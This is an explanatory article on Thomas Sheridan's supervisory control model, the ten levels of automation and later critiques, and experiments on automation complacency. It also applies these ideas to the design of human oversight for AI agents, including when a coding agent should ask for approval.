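# Sheridan's supervisory control model and the human role in overseeing automation

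## What supervisory control is and what the supervisor does

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a computer, watches it run a process by itself for a time, and steps in or reprograms it when needed. Pilots using autopilot work this way, as do operators of nuclear power stations and chemical plants. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the idea with colleagues from the 1960s onwards, starting with mechanical arms operated from far away. Since 2025, researchers have also applied it to people overseeing AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

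### Arms at a distance

In the 1940s engineers at Argonne National Laboratory began to build "master-slave" arms for handling radioactive material. The operator moves a master arm, a slave arm behind the shielding copies the motion, and the master pushes back on the operator's hand whenever the slave meets resistance. This works well over a few metres. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, asked what happens when the slave arm is on the Moon or another planet. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and at least 188 seconds to Mars and back. Operators who see the result of a movement that late fall into a routine of making a short move blind, waiting for the picture to show the result, correcting, and moving again.

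If a job takes N blind moves and the delay is d, waiting adds about N × d to the working time. Twenty moves add 52 seconds of waiting on the Moon and more than an hour on Mars. Nobody can shorten d, so the only way to reduce the waiting is to reduce N. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer beside the remote arm, with enough sensing and programming to finish a small piece of the job before the next instruction came. If four commands replace the twenty moves, the wait on Mars falls to about twelve and a half minutes.

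The same reasoning applied to undersea teleoperators, machines with sensors and actuators that a person controls from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, the report that also introduced the ten-level scale of automation. A teleoperator without a cable has to send its signals by sound. Brooks and Sheridan (1979), in *Superman*, put the delay at one second for every 1,600 metres of depth and estimated that a coarse television picture of 128 by 128 points would take another two seconds to assemble at the surface. Muddy water could obscure the picture completely.

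A robot that worked alone would have made the delay irrelevant. Some undersea jobs are repetitive and suit fixed automation, but many are new each time, and in 1978 no robot could handle those. Sheridan's group therefore settled for modest computer help at the remote end and left higher-level planning and decisions to a person.

### Between direct control and autonomy

Under direct control, the operator's signals go straight to the robot arm and the sensor signals come straight back. Under supervisory control, a computer between the two expands a short coded instruction into detailed movements, reacts to its own sensors along the way, and sends back only what the supervisor needs. A fully autonomous robot has to handle nearly every contingency by itself, while a supervised one relies on a person to choose goals it can achieve and to make up for its limits.

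A calculation in the 1967 article illustrates what the person adds. A gripper has to carry block A to a new place on a flat surface without hitting a wall or a second block, B, which is in the way. The jaws can be open or closed, and the gripper and each block can occupy ten positions along each of two directions. A computer searching for the best sequence of moves has 2 × 10² × 10² × 10², or two million, possible arrangements to consider. If a person tells it to move B aside first and then move A, the computer makes two separate searches of 20,000 arrangements each, because each search involves only the gripper and one block. A present-day computer can easily handle two million arrangements, but every further object multiplies the number by a hundred, so a well-chosen subgoal is still useful.

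The definition of supervisory control that later writers inherited came out of a two-day meeting of nine specialists in Florida in 1983. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives it in a strict and a broad form. In the strict form, the computer "closes a control loop" by acting, sensing the result and acting again, with only general authorisation from the person. In the broad form, the computer may only condense masses of data into a readable display, or turn a command into detailed actions without checking their effect. The supervisor may be unable to tell the two forms apart, since everything reaches him or her through the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy also count simple cases as supervisory control, such as an elevator operator who sees a late passenger and overrides an automatic process by pressing the "door open" button. Sheridan points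 out in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the machine does not have to be far away.

### The five functions

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. (Their own word for the second is "instruct".)

**Planning** means deciding what the computer should do, in what order, and when it should stop. The supervisor needs a fair understanding of the process and, ideally, a way to test the plan. In his chapter on space teleoperation, Sheridan suggests a simulator, where the operator rehearses a manoeuvre on a model of the arm until satisfied and only then sends the commands to the real arm.

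**Teaching** turns the plan into instructions. Ferrell and Sheridan thought the supervisor would need more than one kind of language for this. People have trouble describing small movements they don't normally think about, so the supervisor should be able to show some things by moving a control ("analogic" commands) and specify others with typed words or buttons ("symbolic" commands). Their example of combining the two is typing the word GET and gesturing to pick out the object.

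**Monitoring** is watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments to its settings. No supervisor can follow everything in a complex plant, so Sheridan and Hennessy ask for displays that show only what a decision requires, draw attention to failures, and present possible responses. Extra information can go unused. Sheridan reports that people who receive a full set of probabilities about a system's condition tend to reduce it to an average and discard the rest.

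**Intervening** means interrupting the automatic process to switch tasks, handle an emergency by hand or make a repair. The supervisor needs a quick way to take control but first has to know that something is wrong, which can be hard. A broken component produces no abnormal reading while it is idle, and an abnormal reading may come from a fault much further upstream.

**Learning** means using experience to plan better next time. The supervisor needs a record of what happened and when, which the computer can keep, and a chance to ask what would have happened otherwise.

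Planning, learning and most teaching can be done offline, while the process is not running, but monitoring and intervening must happen while it runs. The five functions also form feedback loops that run at different speeds. Within monitoring, the supervisor watches and adjusts almost continuously. After an intervention, he or she usually goes back to teaching, because the computer needs new instructions before it can resume. The slowest loop runs from learning to planning. For example, a plant operator might adjust a temperature every few minutes, rewrite a start-up sequence after an intervention, and rethink the production schedule once a year.

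Sheridan's list of the supervisor's functions changed over time. In the 1978 undersea project, his group named four roles: planning, ordering the machine to act, adjusting it while monitoring, and intervening. Learning was not among them. A year later, Brooks and Sheridan modelled their list on a boss with subordinates, who plans, teaches, monitors, corrects and trusts. The five-step cycle followed in 1984. *Automation*, an undated essay Sheridan wrote for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists six functions because it separates diagnosing a problem from intervening in it. That separation is reasonable, since an operator can see an alarm, and even stop the machine, without knowing the cause. The later lists omit trust, though Sheridan continued to write about it as something that governs how people carry out the other functions.

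### Sharing and trading control

A supervisor can delegate only part of a task. The undersea group distinguished shared control, in which the person and the computer work on the same task at once, from traded control, in which one hands the task to the other.

When the operator and the computer share control, the computer can relieve the operator or extend what the operator can do. For instance, it can relieve the operator by keeping a gripper level while the operator steers, so that a liquid does not spill. It can extend the operator's abilities by cancelling out the random drift between vehicle and target, so that the operator can work on a moving object as though it stood still. When they trade control, the computer can back the operator up, ready to take over if he or she fails, or replace the operator for that task. An intervention is also a trade, in which the operator takes over from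 the computer.

Brooks and Sheridan concluded from this that equipment should let the operator forget it and feel present at the task while control is shared, but should make any transfer of control unmistakable. In their own system, the master arm jerked slightly as control returned to the operator.

### Taking a nut off a bolt

That system was SUPERMAN, which Thurston Brooks built at MIT for his master's thesis under Sheridan's supervision. It connected a master-slave arm to a computer and a console of buttons. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan assigned the unpredictable parts of a task to the operator and the well-defined parts to the machine, and tested this division in timed trials. Their worked example is a program that removes a nut and drops it in a box.

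The operator first plans the task. The box is always in the same place, but the nut could be anywhere and at any angle. The operator therefore divides the job into an "absolute" routine for the box, which uses fixed positions, and a "relative" routine for the nut, which uses positions measured from where the hand starts.

Teaching the nut routine takes two demonstrations and a handful of buttons. The operator steers the slave hand onto a nut and presses a button to record the position, then sets the strength of the grip with a knob. Next the operator turns the hand through 180 degrees and records that position too. The rest is symbolic. The operator enters a command to pull back a short distance, followed by a test of the force in the direction of the pull:

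- If the force exceeds 100 units, the nut is still on the bolt. The arm moves back, lets go, returns to the first position, grips again and makes another half turn.
- If the force is lower, the nut is free and the routine ends.

The program does not specify the number of turns, and the operator does not need to know it, because the computer repeats the cycle until the test result changes.

A little matrix algebra makes the routine work on other nuts. Let T₀ be a matrix for the position and orientation of the hand at the first recorded point, and Tₖ the matrix for a later point k. The product T₀⁻¹Tₖ then describes point k as seen from the first point, and it stays the same however the nut lies. When the operator brings the hand to a new nut, at T₀′, the computer sends the arm to

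Tₖ′ = T₀′ T₀⁻¹ Tₖ

for each later point. The person finds the nut, which the computer of 1979 could not reliably do, and the computer does the tedious turning. Once the operator has joined the nut routine to the box routine and saved both under a single button, one press runs the whole job and then returns the arm to where the operator left it.

Monitoring begins with that press. A pointer on the screen moves down the program line by line. An operator who doubts a new program can run it one command at a time or at reduced speed. Meanwhile, the computer checks the force on every joint. If the arm hits something, the computer backs it away, sounds a series of beeps, and halts with a message.

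To intervene, the operator presses STOP or pulls on the master arm. After STOP, the operator can resume, jump to another part of the program or go back to manual control. The master stands still while the slave moves, so their positions no longer match when the operator pulls on the arm. If the computer linked them at once, the slave would jump. Instead, the computer keeps the mismatch at takeover and then shrinks it at a steady rate, which the operator can speed up, until the arms line up again. A separate red button cuts the power.

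The operator gets the least help with learning. They run the program, see where it goes wrong, and return to teaching by editing a line, or to planning if the whole approach was bad. SUPERMAN has a command that stores a new position when a tool rack has shifted slightly, but the operator still has to work out why an attempt failed.

### What kind of theory this is

The account of the person running the nut program is not as exact as the program itself. Sheridan's undersea group admitted that no quantitative theory corresponded to their scheme of roles, but defended the scheme as an aid to thinking about which kinds of computer help to build. Six years later, Sheridan and Hennessy found separate models for functions such as monitoring, planning and fault-handling, but none that combined them, and they called the results of a decade's modelling "not very promising". In his essay on automation,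 Sheridan compares the search for a single model of supervision to the search for a single model of management, and does not expect either to succeed.

Ordinary control theory needs equations for the process and a numerical measure of success, and a supervisor rarely has either. Real processes are never fully understood, and people disagree about what counts as success. The five functions are therefore best read as a checklist. A designer can use them to remember that somebody has to notice faults and will need help doing so, but not to predict how many faults that person will miss.

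Sheridan (1992) brought together three decades of this work in *Telerobotics, Automation and Human Supervisory Control*. The book covers theory and models, subtitled "Frameworks and Fragments", then remote arms in space and under the sea, transport and process plants, and finally the social implications.

### Why keep a person, and what can go wrong

Sheridan wanted a human supervisor mainly because designers can automate only what they can predict. For everything else, he wrote in a line that Brooks and Sheridan quote, "we hope the human supervisor will take care of what we don't understand". He also argued that designers should be conservative and keep human judgement in the system because a machine lost on the seabed or in space is expensive. He thought that better computers would take over some human functions while making heavier demands on others.

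The first of these arguments has aged less well because it depended partly on the limits of machines at the time. In the essay, Sheridan also predicts that automation "never will" replace people, but he offers little support for this. The argument from the consequences of failure doesn't depend on those limits, but it assumes that the person will catch the failures that matter, and Sheridan himself gave reasons to doubt that.

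An operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system *seems*, Sheridan and Hennessy point out. An operator who trusts it too little wastes time on checking, or does the job by hand. Ferrell and Sheridan report something similar from the earliest experiments. When the automatic routines for a simulated arm had bugs, operators kept calling up the display to reassure themselves that the system was still working. An operator who trusts the system too much leaves it alone because it has always done well before. Novices can trust a system too much even against the evidence. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 study in which some chose a computer's help for a task that they could visibly do better and faster themselves.

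In his essay, Sheridan lists misplaced trust as one of several forms of alienation, along with deskilling, the "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" and even a sense of enslavement to the machine. He says little more about them, but the 1984 report shows how two of them could undermine supervisory control. Operators who feel unable to cope may avoid acting so that they won't be responsible. The supervisor is also supposed to take over when the automation fails, which requires manual skill that declines without practice. But doing a task by hand to stay in practice is less efficient than leaving it to the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted employers to set an explicit policy on this tradeoff and follow it when judging operators' work.

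## The ten levels of automation and what such scales can show

A supervisor can delegate all or part of a decision to a computer. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report set out ten ways of dividing a decision between the supervisor and the computer. The table lists them in their familiar form.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Finds the options, chooses one and acts |
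| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Chooses from the short list and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Follows the advice or ignores it |
| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Announces an action and carries it out unless stopped in time | Can veto before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reads the report |
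| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to report | Learns only what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens until the person acts or agrees. From level 6, the computer acts by default, so a supervisor who is not paying attention has in effect agreed. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards.

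### The original table

Most people know the scale from the condensed list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The 1978 table ran to three pages. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes it as having one column for what the human does, another for what the computer does, and arrows between them. The person requests options and the computer gets them. One of the two selects an action, the person may have to approve it, and the computer starts it and tells the person what happened. Each level therefore described a whole exchange between the person and the computer, whereas the condensed list mostly describes what the computer does.

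Some of the wording also changed. At the original level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed list gives the person "a restricted time to veto". An operator would probably find these arrangements very different.

The original title also restricted the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", such as whether to close a particular valve. Later writers applied it to entire jobs and machines. Sheridan said in 2000 that the levels "have been taken more seriously than were expected".

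### Four stages and a design procedure

Parasuraman and his co-authors also divided the work a computer can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation. A hospital scanner, for instance, may automate nearly all of the acquisition and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

They also proposed a procedure for designers. The designer picks a stage, proposes a level for it, and first asks how that level would affect the person:

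- **Workload:** does the person have too much to do, or too little?
- **Situation awareness:** does the person know what the system is doing, what that means, and what it will do next?
- **Complacency:** will the person watch the system less than he or she should?
- **Skill:** will the person still be able to do the job by hand?

After the human questions, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. If the proposed level does badly on any of these criteria, the designer tries another. The human questions come first because, as Parasuraman and colleagues put it, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A designer who looked only at reliability could justify a high level of automation that leaves the operator unable to take over.

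Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, to fix a failing test. One version of the agent asks before running each command, while another runs its commands and then reports. For choosing and carrying out actions, the first version is at level 5 and the second at level 7. But the first version also asks before commands that only open a file, so its acquisition stage is at level 5 too, and the programmer gains little from approving those commands.

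Suppose the job takes 120 commands, of which 100 only read files, and the programmer needs ten seconds to judge each one. Approving all of them would take 20 minutes, while approving only the 20 that change something would take a little over three. Considering each stage separately suggests this third design, with information acquisition at level 7 and action at level 5.

The next step in the procedure is to consider the other effects on the programmer. After fifty harmless requests, the programmer may approve the next one unread, and level 5 becomes level 7 in practice. At level 7 itself, the programmer gets a report on work that he or she never saw. Neither level gives the programmer practice at writing commands. The procedure also considers how much harm a wrong action could do. A programmer can usually undo an edit to a file, but not the deletion of a database that has no backup, so a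 designer might reasonably allow level 7 for edits and insist on level 5 for deletions. The procedure doesn't provide a limit for workload or an estimate of how many careless approvals to expect.

The example also shows why the words "single elemental decisive step" mattered. The agent that asks before each command may have chosen its whole approach without asking anyone. In that case, it is at level 5 for each command but at a much higher level for the plan.

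### Must human control fall as automation rises?

On the ten-level scale, people have less control at each higher level of automation. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a false choice and admits that he had repeated it in his own writing. He plots human control and automation on separate axes. A surgical robot can be high on both, since it lets the surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. An airbag has high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano involves high human control and low automation.

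He also marks a danger zone of excessive automation and places the Boeing 737 MAX in it. Its designers were so sure of one automatic system that they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

One reply is that, for a single decision, more automation does mean less human control, because the programmer either can or can't refuse a command before it runs. The surgeon in Shneiderman's example gains control because the robot automates a different part of the work, steadying the instrument while the surgeon decides where to cut. The four-stage model can describe this as a low level of automation for choosing an action and a high level for carrying it out.

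Shneiderman knows about the stages but thinks they still imply that full automation is the goal. That is hard to reconcile with the 1978 report, which recommended modest computer help. Even Johnson and his co-authors, who criticize the scale, read the levels as a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine. Shneiderman is more convincing about the scale's influence. Numbered levels do suggest that higher is better, and the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) also arranged its six levels of driving automation on a single scale.

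### Work that people and machines do together

Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels run in order from less to more automation. At level 3 the computer shortens the list of options, and at level 4 it recommends one. A person who can't see the options discarded at level 3 depends heavily on the computer that discarded them, so level 4 is not clearly the more automated of the two. For example, if a coding agent offers three fixes and all of them are bad, the user can't choose a good one from the list.

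They also point out that a machine's autonomy depends on how its task is defined. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is narrow enough. The cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a Pentagon-sponsored race for driverless vehicles, were fully autonomous on the course but could not have fetched groceries.

They mainly object that the levels divide up work in which the person and the computer continually depend on each other. At level 6 the person has to follow what the computer is doing in order to stop it, yet the original table doesn't include "stop" among its functions. In their alternative, "coactive design", the designer lists what each party needs from the other at each step. To approve an action, the person needs the computer's reasoning and its degree of confidence. The computer needs the approval and any constraints on the action. The designer also lists help that isn't strictly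 necessary, such as a warning that the job is running late.

Part of this criticism applies only to the condensed list, since the two columns and arrows in the 1978 version did show an exchange. The four stages address another part by separating different kinds of work, though Johnson and his co-authors object that they still leave out the dependence between the parties. Shneiderman rejects the premise of teamwork: "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". But the list of mutual needs does not depend on that premise, since a programmer needs to know the reason for a command whether or not the agent counts as a colleague.

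### Levels in the control room

If levels are to guide design, a designer should be able to look up a level and learn roughly how people will behave at it. David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop an earlier set of levels, assessed this idea in a 2018 article. He acknowledged that experiments gave inconsistent results and that existing models might not describe operators in complex systems. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) summarises his proposed remedy, which is to give designers the more detailed descriptions they need of how people respond to each level, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

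Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that more detail would not fix a faulty concept. The best evidence that levels of automation predict performance was a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. It found that higher automation improves performance when it works but worsens it when it fails (the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder). Only four of the 18 studies had used participants other than students. Of those four, one found that routine performance improved with more automation, one found that it declined, and two found no difference.

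Jamieson and Skraaning also cite practitioners who gave up on levels. Several airlines wrote them into their policies, then dropped them because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in almost any combination. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. This evidence is anecdotal, but the airlines' reason is a good one.

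Wickens, who co-wrote the 2000 model, defended it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that simplifying some parts and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) reports a test with expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. The researchers varied how far a computer automated the operators' procedures. Operators handled faults no worse at higher levels of automation, and their situation awareness improved.

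Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised several objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most serious is that the automated procedures never failed. The failure was in a plant valve, which working automation would be expected to help operators handle. The awareness test covered which readings were important, not their current values. The operators' own ratings of how far "out of the loop" they felt did follow the prediction. With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a real difference in performance.

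The objection about the valve seems to rule out this study as a test of what happens when automation fails, but it isn't evidence for the other side. Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in realistic settings, and they call the question open. Until someone settles it, control room designers have little reason to rely on a level for predictions.

### A vocabulary for designers

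Some defenders make a more modest claim for the scale. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, writes that the levels were "never intended to be rigid design criteria". In her view, they helped engineers with no training in human behaviour to picture the range of possible designs and discuss competing ones. This is useful because two colleagues who both want "a human in the loop" may discover that one means level 5 and the other level 6.

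Engineers sometimes take the levels literally. In a talk recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings said that her students, when told of a level five, would set out to design to level five. She explained that a single drone mission has several levels, which vary with the function and the phase of flight. By 2018, according to Kaber, she saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes Sheridan's view that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective".

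### Levels for AI agents

Even so, new scales have kept appearing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts scales for AI agents by whether they grade the agent's performance, the agent's role, or the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help |
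| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and requests changes while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs a password or a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues' scale applies to a whole task, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's applied to a single decision. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as something developers choose, separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. The coding agent that acts and then reports is at level 5 if the programmer can only read the log and switch it off, but may be at level 3 if the programmer can pause it and ask for changes.

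Shneiderman's objection applies here too, because the user's means of control shrink as the level rises. In the test that Feng and colleagues propose, an evaluator first runs the agent without help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent reaches a set success rate. The help it needed determines its level. But an agent can fail alone either because its developers built it to wait for approval or because it isn't good enough. The test would have trouble telling these causes apart, and the scale depends on separating design from capability.

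Other writers have built on these scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five user roles to sort a company's agents by risk, and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels by who may carry out a task, break it into parts, start it, or change how people and AI work together. It matches these levels to ranges on the Sheridan-Verplank scale and allows an agent to have different levels for different tasks.

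Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. A buyer could learn from it what part the user plays, but not whether the agent is safe at that level. In their own example, a level 5 agent that can earn money unaided carries similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. They also accept that level 5 may be justifiable inside a sealed test environment, while a level 4 user may approve dangerous actions without paying attention. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to observe people at work and count the errors they miss.

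## Experiments on speed, errors and missed failures

The earliest experiments on supervisory control compared people who worked through a computer with people who did the same job by hand, and the results mostly favoured supervision. Other experiments counted the computer failures that supervisors missed, and some of those results were much less encouraging.

### The SUPERMAN trials

Brooks and Sheridan set six jobs for SUPERMAN, the arm that ran the nut-removal program. Operators fetched a tool from a rack, put it back, took a nut off a bolt, sorted thirteen blocks into two buckets by size, turned a valve, and shovelled plastic beads that stood in for marine soil. Brooks and Sheridan compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control:

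- switches that moved the arm in one direction at a time
- a joystick that set the arm's speed
- a master-slave arm without force feedback
- a master-slave arm with force feedback, which let the operator feel resistance

Operators watched the arm on television, with either one camera view or two, and repeated each test five times. Every combination would have taken 1,120 runs. Brooks and Sheridan reduced this to 680, partly by splitting the time for a supervised job in two:

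task time = the operator's set-up time + the computer's execution time

Set-up includes, for example, bringing the hand to the nut. The computer then takes about the same time to remove the nut however the hand got there. Suppose it needs 40 seconds, and the operator needs 10 seconds to reach the nut with a master arm but 30 with switches. The supervised job takes 50 seconds with the master arm and 70 with switches, so a supervisor still benefits from good manual controls. The tool rack never moved, so the operator only had to press a button for the two jobs involving it.

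Overall, supervisory control was faster than every kind of manual control except the arm with force feedback, which was slightly faster but more prone to error. Brooks and Sheridan attributed the arm's speed advantage to the computer's calculation time and rigid paths, since people adapted their movements as they went. The results varied by job. In the full report on SUPERMAN, Brooks and Sheridan record that both master-slave arms beat supervisory control at sorting and digging. With one camera view, supervisory control beat all four manual methods at turning the valve.

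Supervisory control usually reduced errors such as collisions and dropped nuts, but it also introduced a new one. Operators sorting blocks sometimes pressed the wrong button, so the computer delivered the block to the wrong bucket.

This is thin evidence for a general claim. Brooks, who had more than 200 hours of practice, was one of the seven subjects and the only one for the valve and the digging. Brooks and Sheridan calculated the times for the supervised nut and valve jobs from the formula instead of running separate trials. They counted only the collisions that operators had while reaching the nut or valve, which assumes that the computer would make no errors. They reported no tests of statistical significance.

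The trials also left out the signal delay that had originally motivated supervisory control. Brooks and Sheridan expected the method to have a larger advantage with a delay. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a preliminary evaluation that shares its title with Ferrell and Sheridan's article, also found shorter task times under supervisory control, and its operators preferred it to manual control. Similarly, Brooks and Sheridan noticed after their trials that their operators, who had complained of fatigue and boredom and needed rests between manual runs, did the supervised runs back to back without complaint.

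These findings all concern what people gain when a computer carries out a job for them. The trials did not include planted faults in the computer's routines, so they can't show whether a supervisor would have noticed one.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought that supervisors would often fail at this. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) starts from a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. In practice the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

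Like Sheridan and Hennessy, Bainbridge expected supervisors to lose their manual skill. An experienced operator moves a chemical process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An experienced operator who has only watched for years may control the process like a novice. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions.

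Operators need a current picture of the process too. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive in the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to act within seconds has no time to prepare like this. The automation can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault, so that the readings look normal until it can no longer compensate.

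Bainbridge cites wartime-era research on vigilance to argue that even a motivated person can't keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's most ambitious argument is that a person cannot monitor a computer that a company installed because it decides better and faster than people do. The person cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Her argument is much stronger where wrong decisions look like right ones, but it goes too far as a general claim, because checking an answer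 is often easier than finding it. For example, a pilot who could not calculate the best route can still see that the aircraft is heading for a mountain.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on simulators. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She thought that failures that develop within seconds required a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build a plant without one if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The less often a system needs human help, the more its owners may have to spend on training operators.

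Later writers have mostly treated these problems as persistent. *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* attributes them to people remaining part of every automated system, which means any such system can fail. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for. But Bainbridge's paper supported its argument with other people's studies and did not establish how many failures a supervisor would miss.

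### The complacency experiments

Raja Parasuraman, who later co-wrote the four-stage model of automation, set out to measure this with colleagues at the Catholic University of America. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults flew a simple aircraft simulation on a computer. Each person did two tasks by hand, keeping a target centred with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks to hold the right level. A third task, watching four gauges for malfunctions, was automated.

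Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the automation caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the problem within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press the right key before the fault corrected itself.

For half the subjects, the automation was equally reliable in every block. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for some of them and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the others. For the remaining subjects, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions. In the last two blocks, the experimenters switched the automation off and did not repair anything for the subjects.

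The constant and alternating groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the alternating group caught significantly more of the automation's misses in every later block. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the automation stopped completely, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

Surprisingly, it made no significant difference within the constant group whether the automation missed two malfunctions per block or seven. With so few people in each condition, a real difference could have gone undetected. Still, the result suggests that people became inattentive because the automation performed consistently, even when it performed poorly.

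Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 subjects in all. When subjects had other tasks besides watching the gauges, those whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its misses than those whose automation varied in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When subjects had only the gauges to watch, both groups caught the misses very efficiently, so the task itself was well within their abilities.

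How much this matters depends on the machine as well as the person. If the machine detects a share *r* of malfunctions, and the person detects a share *d* of those it misses, together they catch

*r* + (1 − *r*)*d*

The table applies this to the two machines in the experiment. The values of *d* are illustrative, although 80% is close to what the alternating group achieved.

| | Machine catches 87.5% | Machine catches 56.25% |
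|---|---|---|
| **Person catches 80% of the rest** | 97.5% | 91.25% |
| **Person catches 40% of the rest** | 92.5% | 73.75% |

On these figures, a good machine with an inattentive supervisor does slightly better than a poor machine with an attentive one, so automation can be worth having even if it makes people complacent. But if the machine stops working, *r* falls to zero and the system catches only what the person catches, which is 40% if they are inattentive and 80% if they are attentive.

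The formula also shows why the supervisor still matters when the machine is very reliable. If a machine catches 99% of malfunctions, a drop in *d* from 80% to 40% lowers the combined rate only from 99.8% to 99.4%, but it triples the number of malfunctions that nobody catches, from two in a thousand to six. Whether this is acceptable depends on what those malfunctions do, and the formula gives all malfunctions equal weight.

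### Was it complacency?

Calling the subjects complacent implies that they watched the gauges less than they should have. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure doesn't prove this, because someone with several tasks can't look at everything at once. To show complacency, an experimenter would first have to work out how often a sensible person would look at the gauges, and then show that the subject looked less often.

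For example, suppose a fault stays visible for ten seconds, and a person glances at the gauges at regular intervals and never overlooks a fault that is showing. Someone who glances every 12.5 seconds will catch 80% of the faults, and someone who glances every 25 seconds will catch 40%. Whether the second person is complacent depends on what they were doing between glances.

In the 1992 experiment, the subjects concentrated on the joystick and the fuel, as Parasuraman and colleagues had asked. The researchers had also warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but a missed malfunction disappeared after ten seconds and had no lasting effect in the simulation. Under those conditions, checking the automation rarely may have been sensible.

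Other results from the experiment are harder to reconcile with the sensible-checking explanation. The alternating group received the same instructions and caught far more failures, yet did not do significantly worse at the manual tasks. The constant group could apparently have checked more often without doing much worse at those tasks either. People with seven failures to find in each block had much more reason to check than people with two, but they did not detect a significantly larger share. A defender of the explanation could answer that the alternating group had a special reason to look, because they couldn't predict how the automation would behave next. The experiment does not settle this, because the researchers recorded which failures people caught but not where they looked.

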